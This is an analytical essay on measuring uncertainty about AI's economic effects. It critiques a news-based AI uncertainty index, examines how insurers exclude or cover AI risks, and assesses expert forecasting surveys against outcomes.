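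The AI index is only weakly correlated with general measures of uncertainty. Its correlation is −0.1 with the VIX, which reflects how much traders expect American share prices to swing, −0.2 with a measure of how hard the economy is to forecast, and 0.2 with the index of policy uncertainty. The general measures correlate with one another at 0.4 to 1.0. They all rose sharply when the Covid-19 pandemic began, while the AI index barely moved.

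The low correlations show that Reyes's index measures something other than general anxiety, but they don't show that it measures uncertainty. A count of articles about any new subject, such as electric scooters, might also have little correlation with the VIX.

### Separating uncertainty from good and bad news

News about AI often gives people reasons for both hope and doubt. DeepSeek's model raised hopes of cheaper AI, but it also made investors doubt Nvidia's value. If share prices move after such a story, an economist needs to know whether people changed their best guess about the future or became less sure of it.

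Reyes therefore built a second index the same way but without the uncertainty words, so it counts all articles about AI and the economy. He worked out what reading on the first index usually goes with each reading on the second, and kept the difference between the actual and usual readings. For example, a reading of 500 on the second index usually goes with about 470 on the first. If the first is at 490, the difference is +20, which he treats as extra uncertainty.

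The second index accounts for 99% of the variation in the headline index, so the headline index almost entirely measures how much newspapers write about AI and the economy. His estimates of uncertainty's effect on the economy rest on the unexplained 1%.

Even this remainder may contain bad news, including firm beliefs that things will go badly. Reyes himself describes it as capturing "adverse assessments" of matters such as job losses. A journalist who becomes convinced that AI will destroy jobs may write "risk" more often while feeling less uncertain.

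Reyes (2026) revised the method in *Uncertainty*, a policy brief published in August. He now keeps the unexplained part only for months with a separately dated AI event, such as a major model release or a new regulation. This removes some random changes in journalists' wording, but it cannot show whether the event made people less certain or merely more pessimistic.

### Estimated effects on the economy

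The table shows the estimated effects on the American economy of a typical unexpected rise (one standard deviation) in AI uncertainty.

| | February 2026 estimate | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Fall 1.1% and stay lower for three years | Fall 0.3%, then move back towards normal |
| Hourly wages | Fall 0.1%, then nearly 0.2% | Fall 0.1% and stay lower |
| Hours worked | Fall nearly 0.2%, recover after about ten months | Fall nearly 0.2%, recover after about ten months |
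| Employment | Falls 0.1%, which could be chance | Stays close to normal |
| Industrial output | Falls 0.2% for a short time | Falls slightly for a short time |

The effects are small. For someone who earns $35 an hour and works 34 hours a week, the August figures mean about 3.5 cents less an hour and four minutes less work a week. Reyes suggests that workers bargain less hard when they fear a machine could replace them, and that employers cut hours before dismissing people they have paid to train.

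Both sets of estimates use data that end in April 2025, so the estimated fall in share prices shrank from 1.1% to 0.3% because the method changed, not because of new events. Reyes's *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy*, a summary for general readers, still gives the larger figure. Without the separation, the estimate becomes a rise of about 0.6%. The share-price estimate is not yet reliable, because both its size and its sign depend on the method. The estimates for wages and hours depend less on it.

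Reyes's results have problems too. The shaded areas in the charts are only 68% margins of error, so even if the model is right, the true effect would fall outside them about a third of the time. In the February results, the separated measure had a statistically clear same-month link only with hours, not with share prices or wages. The model also leaves out inflation and interest rates. Newspapers began to write much more about AI in late 2022, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates and American wage growth was slowing, so the model could wrongly attribute some of the slowdown to AI.

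The averages combine industries with different results. In the February estimates, wages in professional and business services, which includes translation agencies, fell by about 0.2% within six months. Wages in finance rose, although employment there fell, according to the August brief. Reyes suggests that banks may have kept their more skilled staff, which would raise the average wage even if nobody got a pay rise.

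### What the index can show about deep uncertainty

ESCoE's *AI Uncertainty Index*, written by the research centre that publishes the figures, says that the index tracks discussion of uncertainty. Discussion can grow while uncertainty shrinks. For example, an article reporting that insurers had learned to price the risk that people will lose their jobs to AI would contain a term from every group and raise the index, even though it described an uncertainty that had become treatable. Belsunces Gonçalves accuses promoters of AI of keeping its future vague, which would also raise the index.

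Reyes acknowledges that his uncertainty words cover both measurable risk and Knightian uncertainty. "Volatile" usually describes something measurable, such as a share price, while "unknown" may describe something that people cannot measure. The index gives both words the same weight, so nobody can use it to tell how much of the increase is untreatable.

The company names distort the index less than one might expect, because an article about Apple's new phone counts only if Factiva has also filed it under AI or a related subject. But a report on robots in Amazon's warehouses could qualify under automation if it mentioned jobs and the risk of injury. The paper's appendix also lists more keywords than the main text, including "business", "market", "work", "concern" and "fear". Few articles about AI companies would contain none of these words, which may help explain why the index follows general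 AI coverage so closely.

### Whether this uncertainty subsides

Reyes argues that uncertainty about AI, unlike uncertainty about an election, is "cumulative rather than self-resolving" because each advance can raise new questions instead of settling old ones. Kelly imagined the same process in his age of ambiguity. If they are right, the increase in uncertainty could last as long as AI keeps advancing.

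Reyes's main evidence is that wages stay lower for the whole period he examines. But wages could stay lower even after the uncertainty has gone. A worker who accepted a smaller rise in a worrying year may earn less for years afterwards, because employers usually calculate the next rise from current pay. The data also cover only about 30 months after the release of ChatGPT, while his estimates reach 36 months ahead, so the model extrapolates the later effects from shorter-term patterns.

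The index sometimes falls. In February 2024 it was 3.4 standard deviations below the prediction. Reyes does not assume that quieter coverage means people have resolved anything, since journalists may have lost interest. That caution is reasonable, but it should also apply to increases, since journalists may write more because a subject has become fashionable. If only rises count as evidence, the index can never show that the uncertainty has passed.

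How long uncertainty seems to last also depends on who reports it. Wadud (2026), in *How Media Shape Policy Uncertainty*, compared two news-based indices of uncertainty about Chinese economic policy. Changes lasted longer and the pattern was more stable in the index based on Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* than in the one based on mainland newspapers. Both indices concerned the same country's policies, so the difference came at least partly from the newspapers. Reyes's outlets are all Western, and a similar index based on outlets from other countries might suggest a different duration.

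### What an insurer needs

Insurance is a more practical test of whether an uncertainty is treatable. An insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how large they are, which together give a loss distribution. It also needs many customers whose losses are not closely correlated.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI error that costs $1 million. The insurer can expect 100 claims a year. If the errors are independent, the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130, so a premium of $13,000 per company, $130 million in total, would cover the claims in almost any year.

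Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and the danger is a single fault that has a 1% chance each year of striking them all at once. The average is still 100 claims a year, but 99 years out of 100 have no claims and the other has 10,000. Those claims would cost $10 billion, about 77 times the premiums for that year.

Most cases lie between these extremes. If n companies each have a chance p of a loss, and ρ is the correlation between the losses of any two, the standard deviation of the number of claims is

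√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

With the figures above, the standard deviation is about 10 claims when ρ is zero and about 100 when ρ is 0.01, a correlation too weak for anyone to notice by comparing two companies. Adding customers hardly helps, because even with a million of them the standard deviation would still be about as large as the expected number of claims.

An insurer may therefore refuse to cover a loss even when its odds are well known, as they were for the single fault in this example. The refusal is evidence that pooling has failed, but not that the odds are unknown. With real AI models, pooling may fail and the odds may also be unknown, since no one has records of how often a fault in a widely used model harms thousands of companies on the same day. Underwriters could estimate the odds from invented scenarios, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, but the losses would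 still be correlated.

Insurers have growing records of ordinary AI disputes. Carrier Management (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found a 978% increase in AI-related lawsuits between 2021 and 2025, including a 137% increase in 2025 alone. More cases make it easier to estimate the size of a typical loss, but the number of cases is useful for pricing only if insurers can also predict how it will grow. An insurer who had expected as many lawsuits in 2025 as in 2024 would have expected only about 42% of the actual number.

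### Policies that exclude AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they might cover losses it caused. Insurers call this unintended protection "silent" cover. They collected no premium for it and may not know how much of it they have provided. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises companies on how to claim, argues that cyber or property insurance may still pay if an AI failure disrupts a supply chain.

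Many American insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported in October that ISO had filed new forms for use from 1 January 2026. The forms allow insurers to exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI from coverage. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the forms' definition of generative AI, which is based on a system's ability to create content or responses after training on data. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written a broader exclusion in 2025.

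| Exclusion | Type of policy | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary liability | Almost any claim about using or developing AI, including a failure to notice AI content from someone else |

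By late 2025, AIG and Great American had also asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

The ISO forms are optional, and it is unclear how many insurers use them. In a Claims Journal article that Carrier Management republished in July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, said he did not know. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) covers a report that found the market split in September, with most policies still silent on AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not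 checked theirs.

An insurance exclusion moves a loss from the insurer to the customer, but the uncertainty about the loss remains. The customer usually has fewer records and no pool of policyholders to share the loss with. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Claims Journal that policyholders now need to find other ways to reduce their AI risks.

The wording also creates uncertainty. Suppose a translation agency uses software to draft a medicine leaflet, a human translator checks it, and both miss an error in the dose. If a patient is harmed, a court would have to decide whether the injury arose out of generative AI or out of careless checking. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create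 "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers benefit from policies that customers want to buy, but McMullin agrees that no leading case yet shows how courts will read the exclusions. This uncertainty is treatable, because a few rulings or clearer wording would settle most of it.

Insurers may use the exclusion forms because they have no usable odds, because they fear that thousands of customers will claim at once, or because they want to charge separately for cover they used to include for free. Lam argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because without them an underwriter might refuse a customer altogether. The spread of exclusions is therefore weaker evidence of untreatable uncertainty than it first appears.

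### Policies that cover AI

Some insurers sell AI cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Testudo, a specialist AI underwriter, collects data on American lawsuits over generative AI. McMullin expects insurers to adopt exclusions quickly, but says some may instead take advantage of the uncertainty by charging an extra premium for AI risks.

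A performance policy covers failures that people can measure. If a chatbot answered 95% of test questions correctly when the insurer examined it and only 85% six months later, both sides can see the drop. It makes sense for insurers to start with common errors like these, since rare disasters would be much harder to price.

An insurer can sell a policy without knowing the odds of a claim. If it sells 100 policies that each pay at most $1 million, it can lose no more than $100 million, however bad its estimates are. A large insurer might accept that risk to enter a new market and collect claims data. Because low payment limits are a way of coping with uncertainty, high limits at a steady price would be better evidence that someone had treated it.

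### The case that insurance is falling behind

In *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, published in June 2025, Roger Spitz and Olivier Desbiey argue that insurers' problems go well beyond AI. Spitz runs a foresight institute, and Desbiey heads foresight at the insurer AXA. They say that insurers price losses from past data, but unprecedented events are becoming more common and shocks increasingly trigger one another. If so, past data are misleading just as customers' losses are becoming more correlated. They give the effects of AI on society as an example of deep uncertainty.

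The evidence cited includes weather disasters in the United States that cost at least $1 billion each. These averaged 9 a year between 1980 and 2024, but 23 a year between 2020 and 2024. The increase shows that damage rose, but not that disasters became harder to predict, since insurers could have charged for 23 a year if they had expected them. Some of the increase also reflects the number of expensive buildings in places where storms strike.

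Spitz and Desbiey also note that the VIX reached its third-highest level in April 2025, but they attribute this to foreign policy, and Reyes found almost no correlation between the VIX and the AI index. Spitz and Desbiey's other indicators include how often reports use the word "uncertainty" and the Doomsday Clock, which experts set by judgement. Showing that unpredictability is growing faster than insurers can handle would require evidence that their estimates miss actual losses by more than they used to. The paper doesn't compare insurers' estimates with actual losses, and it has no data on losses from AI.

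In the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world* (2026), Spitz adds that "there is no data on the future". Knight's fire insurers had none either, but they could use data on past fires because the causes of fire changed slowly. Past data is less useful for AI because developers replace their models so often.

Spitz suggests premiums that depend on how resilient a customer is, and insurance that helps prevent losses as well as paying for them. A company that can quickly replace a faulty AI model would pay less. This approach could reduce losses, but the insurer would still need to estimate how much the ability to switch models saves before setting the discount.

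### What happened with cyber insurance

All of Spitz and Desbiey's reasons for pessimism also applied in the late 1990s, when insurers began to sell cover against internet-related losses. Insurers had few past claims, attackers kept changing their methods, and one piece of malicious software could strike thousands of customers.

In 2014 ISO issued optional forms that excluded data breaches from general liability policies, much as its new forms exclude generative AI. Companies that wanted protection increasingly bought separate cyber policies, which gave insurers premiums and claims records for those losses. By 2024 customers worldwide were paying about $15 billion a year for cyber cover. The AI exclusions could therefore be an early step towards a market for AI cover, although that would not help companies that need cover now.

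The cyber insurance market grew unevenly. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, but its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck. Around 2020, criminals began locking companies' files and demanding ransoms much more often. Claims on standalone American cyber policies rose from less than half of premiums to roughly 70%. The odds insurers had used for earlier attacks did not apply to the new ones.

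Insurers raised prices sharply and required precautions such as a second login step and separate backups. Prices later fell as insurers returned to the market. The uncertainty about ordinary attacks had become treatable, but this took more than twenty years, and the estimates failed at least once during that time.

Insurers never learned to price the worst cyber losses as they did smaller ones. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies sold by its members to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. Many policies also exclude failures of power grids or the internet. The cyber insurance market exists partly because insurers exclude losses that would hit most customers at once, and a serious fault in a popular AI model could cause such losses.

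AI may also be harder to insure than cyberattacks were. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells underwriters evidence about AI risks, thinks the industry could repeat the mistakes it made with ransom attacks. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports her view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. It also reports that standard cyber precautions did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has an interest in showing that insurers need new evidence, but the figure points to a real difference between the two risks. Cyber insurers could demand backups because everyone knew that good backups let a company restore its files. Insurers cannot offer a discount for an AI safeguard on the same basis until somebody has shown that it reduces losses.

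## Expert surveys and the record of forecasts

An insurer with no claims records can still ask experts what they expect, and so can a government. Surveys measure uncertainty more directly than counts of newspaper articles do, because respondents can give a range as well as a best guess. Once the forecast date arrives, anyone can check whether the outcome fell within the range.

### What economists and AI experts expect

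*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of AI's economic effects, which ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public, and they took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

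The survey describes three scenarios for AI's abilities by 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists surveyed gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

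Respondents then forecast the American economy, first overall and then assuming each scenario. For growth, they also gave a low figure, with a 10% chance that actual growth would be lower, and a high figure, with a 10% chance that it would be higher. The table shows the economists' median answers. Growth is the yearly average over about five years, and labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

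| Forecast | Growth | Low to high | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, overall | 2.5% | 1.0% to 4.0% | 61% |
| 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 1.2% to 5.5% | 59% |
| 2050, overall | 2.5% | 0.4% to 5.0% | 58% |
| 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 55% |

Economists expect great advances in AI but an economy fairly similar to that of 2025, when growth was about 2.4% and labour force participation was 62.6%. The most common reason they gave was that new technologies can take decades to raise productivity, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. AI experts expected higher growth by 2050 if progress is rapid, with a median forecast of 5.3% and a range of 2.3% to 9.3%.

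The range for jobs is also wide. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists put labor force participation in 2050 between 45.5% and 61% if AI progress is rapid. At the lower figure, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

The survey also covered 43 groups of occupations, with translators included among legal, social and cultural professionals. Each respondent ranked only ten groups, so about 16 economists judged each one. For most white-collar groups, about half or more of the economists expected employment to grow by 2030. A language school could learn from this that economists are divided, but not the odds for its own trade.

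### Separating doubt from disagreement

Forecasts can be spread out because people disagree or because each person is unsure. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another expects 3%, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Statisticians compare the two sources by their variance, the square of the standard deviation, because variances can be added. Individual uncertainty contributes 1² = 1. Each forecast is half a point from the average of 2.5%, so disagreement contributes 0.5² = 0.25. Individual uncertainty therefore makes up 80% of the total variance of 1.25.

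One person's uncertainty about growth can be divided again, into uncertainty about AI progress and uncertainty about growth at a given level of progress. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance, and expects growth of 3.3% if it happens and 2.3% if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points in both cases. Uncertainty about which scenario will occur adds 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or about 0.12, to the variance of the forecast. Uncertainty about growth within each scenario adds 1.4², or 1.96. AI progress therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variance. The share is small because rapid progress is unlikely and would change expected growth by less than the usual error in a growth forecast.

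Karger and colleagues applied the same method to the economists' forecasts of growth for 2030, after combining the slow and moderate scenarios into one.

| Source of the spread | Disagreement between economists | Doubt within each economist |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| What growth will be within a scenario | 16.1% | 78.7% |

Individual economists' doubt about growth within a given scenario accounts for 78.7% of the whole spread. Adding their doubt about which scenario will occur raises the share to 83.6%. Neither figure measures doubt about AI alone, because an economist who worries about a recession or a war in 2028 is unsure about growth in every scenario, and the survey had no scenario without AI for comparison.

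Economists expect rapid AI progress to make growth harder to predict. The standard deviation of their combined forecasts of growth in 2030 is 2.0 percentage points if progress is rapid and 1.4 if it is slow or moderate. But much of the 1.4-point spread might exist even without AI.

Karger and colleagues also conclude that economists disagree more about AI's effects than about its progress, contrary to an earlier argument by the economist Tom Cunningham. They are probably right, but the contrast between 16.1% and 0.3% exaggerates the difference. Because the slow and moderate progress scenarios are combined, economists who disagree about which of the two to expect seem to agree about AI and differ only about the economy. A rough calculation from the median forecasts suggests that keeping all three scenarios separate would raise the share of the spread due to AI progress, including both doubt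 and disagreement, from about 5% to between 8% and 9%. The 16.1% also includes disagreement about immigration or ageing, even among economists who agree about everything AI will do.

Disagreement between forecasters accounts for more of the spread in job forecasts that look further ahead. Disagreement among economists within the same scenario makes up 11.6% of the spread in their forecasts of labor force participation for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050. Among AI experts, the share for 2050 is 61.7%. The longer-range forecasts look more like deep uncertainty, because even people who assume the same progress in AI disagree about how it would affect work.

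### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Disagreement is also larger when the questions are about AI itself. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys of LEAP, a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned regularly since June 2025. Across all the questions that let members express doubt, individual doubt made up 49% of the spread and disagreement between them made up 51%.

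A likely reason for the difference is that economists have decades of growth figures to start from, so their best guesses are similar even when they are very unsure. LEAP members had much less evidence to use. When asked how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%, so at least one of these groups gave odds that weren't well-founded.

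The experts on the panel were asked what percentage of its members would choose each scenario in 2030. On average, they expected 23% to choose "rapid" AI progress, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone who is certain that most members will choose "moderate" may still expect 23% to choose "rapid", just as a pollster can expect a candidate to get 45% of the vote and have almost no chance of winning.

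The blogger titotal described the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected the wording. The error probably did not affect the 49% and 51%, because those come from questions that asked members for ranges. Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities of the scenarios, so their 14% does not have this problem. Still, a planner who used the original 23% as a probability would have misread it, because nobody had given that number as a probability.

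### Forecasts for 2025

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked against what happened. The research group Epoch AI helped score a survey in which 421 people, mostly followers of the newsletter AI Digest, predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

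| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research tasks in machine learning (an expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
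| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the main national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly close, with one large miss, on Cybench. That judgment is slightly generous, because the OSWorld result was 66.3% at the time of the analysis but later rose to 72.6%, which turned a small miss into a moderate one.

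The Cybench error seems to have had avoidable causes. Some forecasters reasoned from the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending its past trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these might make their models look dangerous.

Forecasts of effects outside the benchmarks were worse. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, but the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would have improved the forecasts only a little. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. Respondents also overestimated public concern roughly threefold.

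### Eighteen months of underestimates

A later assessment, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026), is much less favourable to forecasters. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred, and only company leaders had overestimated AI, and only slightly.

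Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was higher than most members' forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the same date, but AI had reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability, and it did so in April.

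Nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium list was about 2054. Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, with Claude in November 2026, about 28 years ahead of that estimate. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

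Several differences help explain why the two assessments disagree. The subject alone can't explain it, because both assessments include FrontierMath. The AI Digest group's FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, while Todd's forecast for a year later was far too low.

The period matters more, since the best FrontierMath score rose by about 17 points during 2025 and by more than 50 in the first nine months of 2026. Todd says that in early 2025 forecasters could not tell whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although both are doublings. If scores double at regular intervals, a forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will fall further behind every year.

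The groups also drew on different people. AI Digest respondents followed AI news by choice, whereas the institute picked LEAP's members for their standing in several fields. But enthusiasm for AI cannot fully explain the difference in accuracy, because AI Digest respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than the others.

Todd scored the forecasts in October 2026, which may make the errors look more one-sided than they were. He could already show that a forecast for December was too low if AI had passed it, but he could not show that one was too high until the year ended. For example, he predicted revenue of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. He thinks this may prove too optimistic, but he could not yet count it as a miss.

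Forecasters have been too cautious about what AI can do and what customers will pay for it, but about right so far on the wider economy. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters had expected no large effects on national output or employment by then, and there were none.

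Forecasters were similarly cautious about AI in an earlier tournament, in 2022, when they predicted the scores that language models would reach on three benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the three benchmarks were independent, the superforecasters' combined probability would be about 1 in 740. But faster progress in language models raised all three scores, so it is fairer to count the results as one large surprise. Many of the misses on Todd's list probably share a cause too.

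### Whether people can treat these errors

An uncertainty can be treatable even when the forecast range is wide. If economists' 80% ranges for growth are well calibrated, the truth will fall inside them about 80% of the time, and a pension fund can use them like any other risk estimate. Researchers can check calibration only by collecting many results. Of 50 ranges, about 40 should contain the truth, and if only 25 do, the forecasters are too confident. The questions also need to be ones that don't all depend on the same thing, because one surprise about the speed of AI could push most of the 50 results out of range together. Growth in the late 2040s will provide only one result, too late for anyone who has to decide now.

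Close agreement among forecasters is not reassuring either. The median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5% in every group in the survey, including the public. These forecasts may all be right, but the survey's web pages displayed past growth figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues admit that respondents may have relied on them too heavily. If so, the respondents shared the habit Keynes described of assuming that the present will last. In the forecasts of mathematical progress, a median backed by thousands of hours of expertise was wrong by almost 30 years.

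Consistent errors are easier to deal with because people can correct for them. Todd says that he had noticed his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Others can make similar corrections. Multiplying the AI Digest group's revenue forecast for 2025 by 1.9 would have made it right. Multiplying the superforecasters' $90 billion for 2026 by the same factor gives about $171 billion, which looks closer to the likely result, since revenue had already reached $100 billion by July.

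To that extent, uncertainty about AI benchmarks and revenue was more treatable than the forecast errors suggest. But the correction has to suit the question. Multiplying the forecast of public concern by 1.9 would have made it nearly twice as wrong, and even the SWE-bench forecast was already too high. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored 38 questions from the 2022 contest, found that forecasters who underestimated AI had overestimated progress in climate technology. A correction can also stop working without warning. If AI progress slowed in 2027, people who had learned to raise their forecasts would overshoot.

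Disagreement among forecasters could also help planners if some forecasters are consistently accurate. The median superforecaster in LEAP gave a low forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of them by 2030. The institute hopes to identify the most accurate members and see what else they believe. But in any large group some people will be right by luck, so they would have to do well on new questions before a planner could rely on them.

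None of these corrections helps with a question that nobody asked. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, which the survey had not allowed for, so the question never got an answer.

Written comments can reveal some of what the questions leave out. Among the respondents who expected the most growth by 2030, some wrote that American output might stop being a useful measure, or that the United States might no longer exist. A forecast of 3.5% growth doesn't capture either possibility. LEAP's organisers have also asked members for open-ended lists and written new questions from the most common answers. This widens the survey but can still miss the outcomes most likely to surprise everyone, which are those that only one member, or none, mentions.

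### Measuring doubt again

Researchers can't tell from a single survey whether doubt is growing. They would have to ask the same people the same questions every year, always about a date equally far ahead. Doubt about 2030 will shrink by 2029 simply because the date is near. Five-year forecasts made every year from 2026 would avoid this problem. Researchers could then track how wide the forecast ranges are, how much people disagree, and how often the outcomes fall inside the ranges.

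Researchers could compare each year's expert forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the latest trend. If experts beat the rule one year ahead but not three, their prediction horizon is between one and three years. A horizon that shortened for several years and then recovered would be good evidence of a temporary increase in uncertainty. AI systems could answer the same questions every month at little cost. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between the best AI systems and ten professional forecasters.

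Only fragments of such a series exist. In February 2026, LEAP members answered a shortened version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The median economist on the panel gave rapid AI progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. The typical range for growth in 2030 was also wider, at 0.6% to 5.0% instead of 1.0% to 4.0%. The upper end of the range for superforecasters rose only from 4.0% to 4.4%.

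This could be a sign of growing doubt, but the two surveys had different respondents and were only a few months apart. The time respondents spent may also matter. Members took a median of 44 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys, and someone with 44 minutes may give rougher ranges than someone with eight hours. The economists' ranges for 2050 were almost equally wide in both surveys.

LEAP also asked its own members again about AI's overall impact between April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations since the middle of 2025. Their best guess can rise whether their uncertainty grows, shrinks or stays the same. People who use their evidence well should be about as likely to revise a forecast down as up, because anyone who expects to raise it next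 year has reason to raise it now. If the panel's expectations rise every time LEAP asks, its members are still making an error they could correct.
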